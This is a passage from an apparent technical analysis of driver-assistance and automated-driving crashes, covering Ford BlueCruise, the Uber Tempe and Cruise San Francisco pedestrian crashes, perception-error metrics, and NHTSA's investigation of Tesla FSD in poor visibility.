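In San Antonio, the view of about 400 metres was more than twice the longer distance. In Philadelphia, the curve and crest of the road limited the view to about 160 metres, even with no traffic in the way. At 72.4 mph, a system braking at 4 m/s² would have had to recognise the Elantra within 13 metres of travel after it came into view. At 45 mph, it would have had 99 metres.

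Two seconds before impact, the Ford was 64 metres from the Elantra. Hard braking from that point would have cut the impact speed to about 41 mph. A car doing 45 mph would have stopped with 25 metres to spare.

If the sensors had still detected the Elantra only at 15 metres, a car travelling at the 45 mph limit would have covered ten of those metres during the half-second delay and hit it at 41 mph. But at a lower speed, the software has more time and receives more images over the same stretch of road. Ford's system had also performed well in lower-speed tests with stopped vehicles. The NTSB concluded that at 45 mph the collision warning and AEB would have been more likely to alert the driver sooner or reduce the severity of the crash.

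It also concluded that both crashes were likely outside the capabilities of these two systems, because each involved a stationary vehicle, highway speed and darkness. The evidence is indirect, as investigators did not test a Mach-E under those conditions. They relied partly on Ford, which said it would not expect current AEB systems that combine radar and camera to reach the confidence level needed to act. They also looked at the test programmes in use when Ford built the cars. For a stopped vehicle, the US government's rating programme tested AEB at up to 25 mph and collision warnings at up to 45 mph, while Euro NCAP, its European counterpart, went up to 80 km/h (50 mph). The Mach-E did well in these tests, but they did not measure its performance at 70 mph. The owner's manual gives the car's top speed as the upper limit for detecting vehicles, including stationary ones, and warns that darkness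 can reduce performance. A later US standard for AEB covers such scenarios.

### The driver as a safeguard

Makers can justify imperfect perception in a Level 2 system on the ground that the driver is watching and will brake for whatever the system misses. The chance of a collision with a stopped car is then

P(collision) = P(system fails to respond) × P(driver fails to respond, given that the system has failed)

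For ACC above the cutoff, the first factor is 1. Unless AEB acts, everything depends on the second.

An invented example shows how sensitive that factor is to inattention. Suppose an attentive driver fails to respond to a stopped car once in 10,000 encounters, and a distracted driver once in 10. If drivers are distracted 2% of the time, they fail in about 21 of 10,000 encounters, 20 of them while distracted. If the automation raises distraction to 10% of the time, they fail in about 101. The maker could still truthfully say that drivers supervise the system 90% of the time, even though they would fail nearly five times as often.

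Automation does seem to have this kind of effect. The NTSB cites several studies in which drivers using a Level 2 system did more things unrelated to driving, or looked away from the road for longer, than when driving themselves. It also cites a comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, which found that Nissan and BMW cars with Level 2 systems did not crash less than similar cars with only crash-avoidance functions. That finding is evidence against a safety benefit from Level 2, but it does not show that Level 2 causes more crashes.

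Drivers are also bad at noticing rare events. In a laboratory experiment cited in the report, people watched brief clips of road scenes, only 1% of which contained a hazard, and missed 57% of the hazards. A driver using BlueCruise at 70 mph may go months without meeting a stopped car in an otherwise clear lane, and each uneventful trip gives her more reason to trust the system. The San Antonio driver had bought his car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles, and investigators believed he understood the system's limits. The NTSB still concluded that he relied on it too much.

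### Glances that reset the timer

In addition to its instructions, Ford uses a camera on the steering column to track the driver's eyes and head. The car warns the driver after five seconds of looking away from the road. If the driver still does not look up, the warnings grow more urgent and the car finally brakes. However, the five-second timer restarts whenever the software detects a glance at the road, even one lasting 0.2 seconds. A driver who glanced up for 0.2 seconds after every 4.8 seconds of looking away would spend 96% of the time looking away and never receive a warning. At 74.7 mph, a car covers 167 metres in five seconds, more than either of its stopping distances in the table.

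The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station on the centre screen. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2. He later told Ford he was "definitely paying attention to the road". The monitoring software rated him as attentive throughout those five seconds, with medium to high confidence.

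His first glance at the road in this period began 3.6 seconds before impact, when the Honda was 120 metres away. If he had recognised the danger at once and braked hard 1.5 seconds later, he would still have hit the Honda at about 26 mph. He might have steered round it, but during the 0.4-second glance the Honda's image grew by only an eighth, which was a weak cue that the car was stationary. By his second glance, the Honda was 53 metres away.

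He had also received warnings 29 and 8 seconds before impact. The second came when the Honda was about 270 metres away on a straight, lit road, so it was early enough. It presumably made him look up, because the warnings did not escalate, but within three seconds he was looking at the screen again. In the last 30 seconds, he spent 14 to 20 seconds looking away from the road.

Euro NCAP's current criteria for driver monitoring are stricter. They call for a warning when the driver looks away for three seconds, or when repeated short glances away add up to ten seconds in any 30. The driver has to look at the road for two seconds to reset the count. None of the San Antonio driver's last three glances at the road would have reset it, and his total time looking away was well over the limit. An earlier or repeated warning might have kept his eyes on the road, though the NTSB did not test this.

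### A phone in the line of sight

In Philadelphia, the monitoring software recorded the driver as looking at the windshield throughout the last five seconds before impact, and rated her attentive with high confidence. A photograph from the monitoring camera two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators thought it was probably a phone, but they could not obtain hers to check whether she was using it.

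To test whether the camera could be wrong about this, they put another driver in a Mach-E in the same position and had him look at a phone resting on the wheel. The software classed his gaze as directed at the windshield, whether he held the phone upright or sideways. The camera faces the driver, so an object between the steering wheel and the windshield can be outside its view. When he looked just below the windshield, the software correctly classed his gaze as off the road. The eye tracking therefore worked, but gaze direction does not show what a driver is looking at or whether they have taken it in. Ford's monitoring also could not recognise that a driver was drunk.

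The Philadelphia driver might well have crashed without BlueCruise, since she was drunk and speeding. The San Antonio crash is stronger evidence against relying on drivers to supervise the system, because the police saw no signs that the driver was intoxicated, he knew the car, and the monitoring system worked as Ford had designed it. Ford's precautions were also better than those of some rivals, because BlueCruise monitored drivers' eyes instead of only sensing their hands on the wheel, and Ford restricted hands-free driving to roads it had approved. The IIHS and Consumer Reports, a consumer testing organisation, rated BlueCruise favourably against other systems.

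A carmaker that relies on drivers to supervise its system also needs to know how often they fail to do so. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash after two weeks, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB called. The data Ford received from its cars did not include whether the airbags had deployed. American rules require carmakers to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems, but only those they know about. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford reported 35 such crashes and Tesla reported 2,439, about 85% of the total. The NTSB thought that differences between the systems could not explain such a large gap, and pointed to Tesla's automatic crash data. A low count from other carmakers is therefore weak evidence that their drivers supervise well.

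### NHTSA's investigation

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of BlueCruise on 25 April 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA25001, on 17 January 2025. The analysis covered an estimated 129,222 Mach-Es from model years 2021 to 2024. By then, the agency knew of four frontal collisions in these cars, including the two fatal ones. Two other Ford models, with a related system that requires hands on the wheel, had been in similar crashes.

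The agency also reviewed 2,004 non-crash reports from a wider group of about 2.5 million Ford and Lincoln vehicles. Many described ACC failing to slow for a stopped or slow vehicle, so that the driver or AEB had to brake hard. These reports partly support Ford's reliance on the driver, because the driver or AEB did prevent a crash. But the drivers often wrote that they had not expected ACC to fail, which suggests they had been counting on it. NHTSA concluded that limits in detecting stationary vehicles at highway speed and in darkness appeared to be a factor in the collisions.

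NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025), sent to Ford on 18 June, defines the alleged defect as a failure to avoid or mitigate a crash with a vehicle or object ahead. The agency asked Ford to justify every rule that limits braking by speed or type of hazard, explain how it chose the thresholds, and list the alternatives it considered. Ford also had to provide any research on how quickly drivers react when the system needs them, and on whether customers' expectations match what it can do. NHTSA also asked how many miles customers had driven with BlueCruise engaged, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. The agency had not yet decided whether the design was a safety defect. It usually aims to complete an engineering analysis within 18 months, which in this case meant by July 2026.

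### The recommendations and Ford's position

The NTSB named the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes. It also listed contributing causes. In San Antonio, this was the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda. In Philadelphia, they were the driver's speed and Ford's failure to tie BlueCruise to its speed-limit function, which adjusts the cruising speed using road signs and map data. Drivers could use BlueCruise without this function or set the function to allow up to 20 mph above the limit. Even with it on, the car in Philadelphia could have gone through the work zone at 65 mph.

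The NTSB issued six new recommendations, which it has no power to enforce. It asked Ford to make its driver monitoring add up short glances away from the road and distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone. It also asked Ford to keep AEB on whenever BlueCruise is engaged, since drivers could switch it off, and to allow less speeding. In three of the recommendations, the board asked NHTSA to require effective driver monitoring, recording of what Level 2 systems do, and automatic notice to the manufacturer after a crash. In the last, it asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on Level 2 design, including maximum speeds based on what the systems can handle.

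Ford told investigators before the recommendations appeared that its caution about false detections was consistent with the rest of the industry. That may be true, but it is a weak defence if the whole industry relies on drivers in the same way. Euro NCAP now tests how ACC responds to a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 130 km/h (81 mph), so at least one test programme treats responding to stationary vehicles as a task for ACC.

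None of the six recommendations is for Ford to remove the cutoff. Lower maximum speeds would reduce the cutoff's effect, because ACC can respond to stationary vehicles at speeds below it. At the time of the two crashes, BlueCruise allowed speeds up to 80 mph with hands off the wheel and 113 mph with hands on.

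## Objects detected but misunderstood: the Uber and Cruise pedestrian crashes

On 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Both cars detected the pedestrian early, but their software misjudged what she was, where she was or where she would go next. The Ford in Philadelphia, by contrast, registered the stopped car only at the last moment.

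### Tempe: 5.6 seconds of tracking

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own automated driving system (ADS), which was still under development. The car had one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. An operator was on board to take over in an emergency. According to the NTSB, the car was travelling at about 45 mph, the speed limit, on a dry road with street lighting. The pedestrian was crossing from left to right, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk.

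The software used an object's class and past positions to predict where it would go. Each known class had typical goals. For example, a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally continue along the lane. An object of unknown type, labelled "other", had no goal, and the software assumed it would stay where it was. Whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored its earlier positions.

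| Time before impact | Speed | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the lane to the Volvo's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 44.7 mph | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between staying still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Stays still |
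| 2.5 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | Other | Stays still, partly in the Volvo's lane |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the Volvo's lane, on a collision course |

None of these predictions had her walking across the road. Judging by the lane widths, she covered about nine metres between the first detection and the impact. The software kept discarding the record of her positions, which would have shown her moving steadily to the right regardless of how it classified her.

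Uber's software never classed the woman as a pedestrian, and even that might not have been enough to predict that she would cross. The software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from their observed speed, and only if it classed them as pedestrians continuously. Yet Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, their operators had occasionally met people crossing mid-block, and Uber trained the operators to handle such crossings. In ISO 21448 terms, this was an insufficiency in the specification, and Uber already knew about the triggering condition.

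### A deliberate delay before braking

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of the object, which it had classified as static. The pedestrian was walking in that direction, so by 1.2 seconds the plan no longer worked and the software registered an emergency.

Uber had programmed the car not to brake for the first second of an emergency, a feature it called "action suppression". It defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, though the car did not alert her. Uber wanted to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres, the same concern that led Ford to restrict its adaptive cruise control.

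After that second, the car would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow down gently, which would do little to make an unavoidable crash less severe. In Tempe, the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, looked up about a second before impact and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

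Removing the delay alone would have made the crash less severe but would not have prevented it. Based on the logged speeds, the Volvo was about 22 metres from her when the emergency began. If it had braked at 7 m/s² from that moment, it would have hit her at about 17 mph. But with the limit on how fast braking could build up, it would have hit her at about 30 mph.

The car lost more time earlier. Two seconds before impact, it was 38 metres from the pedestrian, just far enough to stop by braking at 7 m/s² after a half-second delay. It had already been tracking her for 3.6 seconds, so a correct prediction of her path at any point in that time could have saved her.

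Volvo's own AEB might also have done so. Uber's design switched it off whenever the ADS was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between competing commands. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, its AEB avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, which favours Volvo, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got similar results on a track with a standard XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without replacing all of its capabilities.

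### San Francisco: a pedestrian thrown into the lane

The Cruise taxi faced a much rarer situation. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash for the company, and Cruise (2024) filed a heavily redacted copy of the analysis with California's Public Utilities Commission.

At 9:29 p.m., the empty taxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. On the far side of the intersection, a pedestrian was walking across the road against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

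In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, criticises the Cruise robotaxi for accelerating towards the pedestrian before anything had gone wrong. It sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was in its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but speeding up left less time to deal with a surprise. Koopman also considers it contrary to California's traffic rules.

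The software predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision between them, but it checked only whether either path would conflict with the taxi's. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph, carried her on its hood and roof, and threw her into the taxi's lane.

| Time relative to the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian; the taxi is doing 17.6 mph |
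| −1.9 s | By now the taxi's software tracks her only intermittently |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the taxi's lane, 6.6 m short of the eventual point of contact |
| −0.3 s | The software classes her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 s | The taxi sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 s | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts moving again |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good |

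The taxi braked because it detected something unidentified in the space in front of it, not because it was tracking a pedestrian. This simpler check worked when classification and tracking had failed, but too late to reduce the taxi's speed by more than half a mile per hour before impact.

Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided her completely only if it had sent the brake command by the time she landed in its lane, which leaves no time to recognise her. It concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. That is hard to reconcile with the published speeds, which imply that the taxi was then about 23 metres short of the point of contact. From 17.6 mph, it needed only about eight metres to stop, assuming a half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s². A human driver might well have failed to stop in time, since Exponent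 gives a typical reaction time of two to three seconds for an unexpected hazard at night, but a computer with a rule to brake for a collision in the next lane would have had time.

### Why the taxi drove on

After the impact, a separate part of the software had to work out where on the taxi the collision had occurred. It used the pedestrian's track from just before contact, when only one raised leg was in the lidar's view. The track placed her beside the taxi instead of in front of it, so the software registered a side impact.

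The taxi would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact of this kind. After a side impact, which the software ranked as less severe, it was programmed to pull over in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but the lane's edge was mislabelled on its map. A twentieth of a second after stopping, it moved off to find a better place to pull over and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (six metres), at up to 7.7 mph.

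One of the taxi's side cameras showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software detected the legs briefly but did not classify or track them. It stopped the taxi because one rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which it treated as a sign of a malfunction. Koopman notes that the taxi might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. Remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. He argues that the taxi should have waited for them before moving.

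The wrong position, together with the map error, led to this second movement. The intermittent classification played no part, because after a collision the software treated anything other than a motor vehicle or large object as a vulnerable person. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covers all 950 units of its driverless software. The company wrote that the updated software would have kept the taxi stationary. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a collision of this type with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, even showing that the rate was below one in 10 million miles would take 30 million miles without such a collision. Cruise could hardly have relied on test drives to find the problem, but a simulation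 of a person lying in front of the car might have revealed it.

The remedy changed only the software that detects collisions and chooses how the car responds. Neither filing describes a change to the tracking that lost the pedestrian or to the prediction that did not account for the Nissan. NHTSA had opened a wider investigation of how Cruise cars behaved near pedestrians after two crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

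### What the companies changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the Tempe crash and resumed nine months later, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. The NTSB describes changes to nearly every step that had failed:

- The software kept an object's past positions when its class changed.
- It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk.
- It braked without the one-second delay, even if braking could only soften the impact, and the braking could build up four times as fast.
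- Volvo's AEB stayed on, after Uber moved its own radars to another frequency.

Uber simulated the Tempe crash with updated software from September 2018, which correctly classified the pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and braked in time. This shows only that the changes dealt with one known crash in the company's own simulation. Uber also reported that removing the delay had not increased false alarms, but it had tested this only at speeds up to 25 mph. False alarms might be more common at 45 mph, because the software has to assess hazards from further away.

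The company also put a second person back in each test car, after removing one in late 2017 to run more cars. It added a camera that warned inattentive operators and reported them to a supervisor, and it set up a safety department independent of the developers.

The most visible changes at Cruise followed from how it had dealt with regulators. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report Cruise filed with Exponent's, found that staff played or tried to play the full video to regulators but did not point out the dragging. Poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise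 "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

Quinn Emanuel recommended that a regulatory lawyer and either a chief safety officer or a senior engineer approve every crash report. The change would be modest but important for safety assurance, because when a car has no driver, its maker has the best evidence of what happened, and regulators cannot judge the perception system without all of that evidence.

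Neither programme still exists in its original form. Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora in December 2020, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

### Six kinds of error

"Missed detection" is too broad a term for what happened in these crashes. It helps to distinguish six errors a driving system can make about a real object.

| Error | What goes wrong | Example |
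|---|---|---|
| Missed object | The software reports nothing where there is a real object | The Ford in Philadelphia registered no vehicle ahead for at least a second |
| Late detection | The report comes too late for the car to respond safely | The same Ford registered the stopped car at 15 metres |
| Wrong class | The software takes the object for something else | Uber's software classed a pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other" |
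| Wrong position or speed | The object is real, but its location or movement is wrong | Cruise's software placed a pedestrian beside the taxi instead of in front of it |
| Broken track | The software fails to connect new detections with earlier ones | Uber's software dropped the pedestrian's history at each change of class |
| Wrong prediction | The software expects the object to go somewhere it does not | Uber's software predicted that the pedestrian would move along the left lane |

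Perception software can also mispredict how an object will move after classifying it correctly. In April 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 300 vehicles because it could mispredict the movement of buses and tractor-trailers (*Ads software error may cause crash*, 2023). These vehicles bend in the middle, so the front and rear can move in different directions.

One error often causes the next. In Tempe, misclassifying the pedestrian broke the track, and the broken track led to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path. Uber could stop this sequence by keeping the tracking history, even if the classifier remained just as unreliable. In San Francisco, poor tracking produced a wrong position, which led to the wrong manoeuvre.

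Each kind of error needs its own test. Engineers can count how often one class is mistaken for another, measure position errors in metres, count broken tracks, and compare the predicted position with the true one a few seconds later. Recall measures only the share of objects that were detected. On the Tempe drive, the pedestrian would have counted as detected for most of the last 5.6 seconds if class were ignored, but as missed throughout if the class "pedestrian" were required. Neither score would have shown that the software predicted she would stand still or move along the lane.

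### Weighting errors by their consequences

Average recall can hide important failures even when a detector simply misses an object. Suppose engineers test two detectors on a recording with ten images a second. The recording contains 1,000 labelled objects, counting each object once for every image it appears in. Both detectors find 990, so both have a recall of 99%.

One detector's ten misses are all of parked cars 80 metres away on the other side of the road, and they make no difference to how the car drives. The other detector misses a pedestrian in ten successive images, just after she steps into the road 25 metres ahead. At 50 km/h, the car could have stopped in 19 metres with hard braking, six metres short of her. The ten images span one second, so the car travels another 14 metres before it begins to respond, and it hits her at about 40 km/h.

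A weighted recall can separate the two detectors:

weighted recall = Σ wᵢdᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here dᵢ is 1 if the detector finds object i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the weight engineers give the object. They might set wᵢ to 1 if the car must respond to the object within three seconds, and to 0 otherwise. If 40 of the 1,000 labelled objects meet that condition, including all ten images of the pedestrian, the detector that misses the parked cars scores 100% and the one that misses the pedestrian scores 75%.

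Weighted recall still does not show whether an object was missed in consecutive images. If the ten misses involved ten different pedestrians, each missed in one image, weighted recall would again be 75%, but a tracker would easily bridge the gaps of a tenth of a second. Engineers therefore also need to measure the longest run of misses for each object, and can require the detector to keep it within a limit.

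Running the car's planning software twice on the same recording, once with the true objects and once with the detector's output, gives a better estimate of the real consequences of an error. The parked cars make no difference to the plan. For the pedestrian, the car brakes under one plan but not the other, and the difference in impact speed measures how serious the error is. This method can also capture wrong positions, wrong classes and broken tracks, because they all affect the plan.

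This comparison is reliable only if the planning software is good, though. Uber's software did not include crossing mid-block among a pedestrian's possible goals, so it might have planned badly even with perfect information about her. Its plans with and without the perception errors would then have been similar, making the errors look harmless.

The San Francisco crash shows a problem with the weights. By the time the software began to lose track of the pedestrian, she had left the taxi's lane, and neither she nor the Nissan was predicted to re-enter it. A measure that weights objects by their predicted path would have given almost no weight to this failure, two seconds before the taxi hit her. To avoid this, engineers would have to give a high weight to everyone within a few metres of the car's path, wherever they seem to be going. On a busy city street that could include dozens of people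 who never come into danger, and the weighted score would again average over many harmless misses.

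## Cameras in glare, fog and dust: the investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) concerns sun glare, fog and airborne dust that degrade the camera image. The failures in Tempe and San Francisco came at a later step, when the software misinterpreted data about a pedestrian whom the sensors had detected early. FSD is a Level 2 system that drives on city streets and highways under the driver's supervision, and it relies on cameras alone. The agency is examining whether the software detects when the camera images are too poor to use safely, and whether it warns the driver in time.

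### Nine crashes and an update

On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, of about 2.4 million Teslas. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened after a car entered an area of reduced visibility with FSD engaged. One of the cars, a 2021 Model Y according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, killed a pedestrian.

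The evaluation lasted 17 months, about twice the agency's target. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars, including the 2025 and 2026 model years. By then the agency had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the evaluation, reports that FSD either did not recognise that common road conditions had impaired its cameras or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, though the summary does not give the number. In each, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

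The detector missed a vehicle, and at the same time the software that should have recognised the poor visibility gave no useful warning. NHTSA calls this software "degradation detection". Tesla developed the software in mid-2021, when the company began to drop radar, and sent it to new and existing cars as an update.

In 2024 the agency described the alleged defect as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. By 2026 it described it as a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver. The second problem is easier to fix, because no maker can promise that a camera will show a car through dense fog. Tesla could improve the warnings and leave the object detector as it is, but that would help only drivers who are ready to take over.

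Tesla reported the fatal crash on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to degradation detection the next day. The timing suggests that the crash prompted the update, though NHTSA does not claim this. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. It might not have prevented them, since a driver would still have had to act on the earlier warning. Nine crashes are also too few to estimate the share of affected crashes precisely. If they were a random sample, three out of nine would be compatible with a true share of about 7% to 70%.

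In the summary that opened the engineering analysis, NHTSA (2026) extended its concern to degradation detection "both as originally deployed and later updated". The agency did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

The count of nine is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying FSD crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting in some periods. In a separate audit, NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) refers to numerous Tesla reports filed several months or more after the crashes. Tesla still reports far more Level 2 crashes than any other maker, but counting the relevant ones also requires someone to establish that glare or dust was present. If the software did not register those conditions, the car's log may not show them. The engineering analysis will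 also cover six more recent incidents that may be related.

### What NHTSA asked for in July 2026

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, contains 24 requests. They cover much of what a safety case for FSD in poor visibility would need.

The agency asked for the maximum distances at which the system can detect an object and classify it in clear light, fog, smoke and glare. These distances limit how fast the car can safely travel. Suppose fog cuts the detection distance to 50 metres. With a half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s², a car can stop within that distance from speeds up to about 52 mph. If the car relies on a driver who starts braking 2.5 seconds after a warning, the limit falls to about 32 mph. Knowing these distances would let the agency check whether FSD slows down enough in fog, or stays engaged when it should hand over to the driver.

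NHTSA also asked how long each step of a warning takes, from the moment an obscured area comes into view, through the system's recognition of it, to the alert and any disengagement. At 65 mph, a driver with the same reaction time and braking needs a warning 4.6 seconds before the car would reach a stopped vehicle to avoid hitting it. If the warning comes at four seconds, the car hits the vehicle at about 34 mph, and at three seconds it hits at about 57 mph. A warning less than 2.5 seconds before impact, such as an alert "immediately before the crash", does not reduce the speed at all.

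For each crash, Tesla had to list the alerts about degraded visibility during that drive, including any that the driver could not see or hear. Investigators could use this list to tell whether the software failed to recognise the conditions, or recognised them but had faulty rules for warning the driver.

In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asked for the reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers. A driver who is looking at the road or a phone can easily miss a yellow message but can still hear a chime. Tesla could argue that needless chimes teach drivers to ignore them, but it would need data to show that this was happening.

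The agency has also asked Tesla to define "regressions", a term Tesla uses often in its internal documents as a measure of performance. It wants any earlier definitions too, and the validation Tesla did in reduced visibility before and after it moved to cameras alone. In software engineering, a regression usually means that a new version does worse at something an older version did well. The definition matters because total failures can fall while failures in some conditions rise. If a new version fixes 200 failures in clear weather and introduces 30 in glare, it has 170 fewer failures overall. Tesla could describe it as an improvement, but it is more dangerous when the sun is low.

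In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla called "direct photon counting" a breakthrough that eliminates the effect of glare. The phrase seems to mean that the neural network receives the camera sensor's raw readings instead of a processed picture. This could help because raw readings can record smaller differences in brightness. In an invented example, a dark car has a brightness of 10 and the road behind it 20, and stray sunlight in the lens adds 90 to both, giving 100 and 110. If the brightest reading is 10,000 and the processed picture divides that range into 256 equal steps, each step is about 39 units wide, and the car and the road get the same value. With 4,096 steps, as in a 12-bit raw reading, they are four steps apart, so the car can still be distinguished from the road.

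Raw readings can't help where the sun has saturated the sensor, because all the affected pixels show the maximum value. They help less in dense fog or dust, where little light from the vehicle ahead reaches the camera. NHTSA asked Tesla for the results of tests in reduced visibility, the hardware and software versions that have the capability, and its view of whether that capability would have improved the response in each crash.

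Electrek (2026) singled out NHTSA's request about an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had submitted during the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA considers the document relevant to the redesign of degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. The agency asked for the test records behind it and all internal messages about it. The title alone proves little, but if the document contains measurements of crashes or near misses in which radar helped, they would show what Tesla gave up by removing radar. They would also show what Tesla knew and when, which would determine when its five-day period for reporting any safety defect began.

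To compare the number of crashes with the distance driven, NHTSA asked for monthly mileage since July 2024, broken down by driving mode and model. These figures would give a crash rate for FSD, but not a rate in fog or glare, because the request does not separate miles by visibility. The period also begins after the fatal crash.

The last group of requests concerns what drivers believe. The agency listed 15 public statements and asked whether each was accurate. They included Tesla's claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and a claim by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver can see fog but can't see how well the cameras work in it, and such statements encourage her to assume that they work well enough. In an email in the investigation file, Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defects office, also questioned a function that seemed to recommend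 FSD to drowsy drivers. A warning about visibility is of little use to a driver who has engaged the system because she is tired.

### Tesla's answer

Tesla's 24 answers to NHTSA were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on "Radar Saves Us", regressions, photon counting and the individual crashes. Answers on detection ranges, alert timing and the change of alert colour were still due in August. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the engineering analysis as still under way. If NHTSA meets its usual 18-month target, the analysis will end in September 2027.

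The public may see little of what Tesla sends NHTSA. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asked the agency to withhold a presentation on photon counting, saying it would reveal details of its cameras, software and validation to competitors. Two weeks later, NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) recorded that another Tesla response had no public version because the request for confidentiality covered all of it. Tesla sought confidentiality "in perpetuity" for a further submission. Competition is a plausible reason to withhold source code or training data, but a much weaker one to withhold the distance at which FSD detects a car in fog, since drivers need that information to supervise the system.

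### How a system can check its own cameras

A camera in fog still outputs an image, and a detector that finds nothing in it returns an empty list of objects, just as it would on an empty road. Software needs other evidence to tell the two situations apart.

The simplest check is for an obstruction on the lens. When the car moves, the scene moves through the image but a patch of mud stays in the same place, so software can look for regions that remain blurred or unchanged over many images. This works for dirt and for snow, which can block the cameras used in automated parking, but not for fog or airborne dust, which change with the scene.

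Software can also measure the quality of the image. In uniform fog, the contrast of an object against the background falls exponentially with distance:

C = C₀e^(−3x/V)

Here C₀ is the contrast in clear air, x is the distance, and V is the visibility, defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. If V is 100 metres, a vehicle 50 metres away keeps 22% of its contrast. The software can therefore estimate V from how quickly lane markings or roadside edges fade with distance. This method needs visible edges, so it works less well at night or on an unmarked road.

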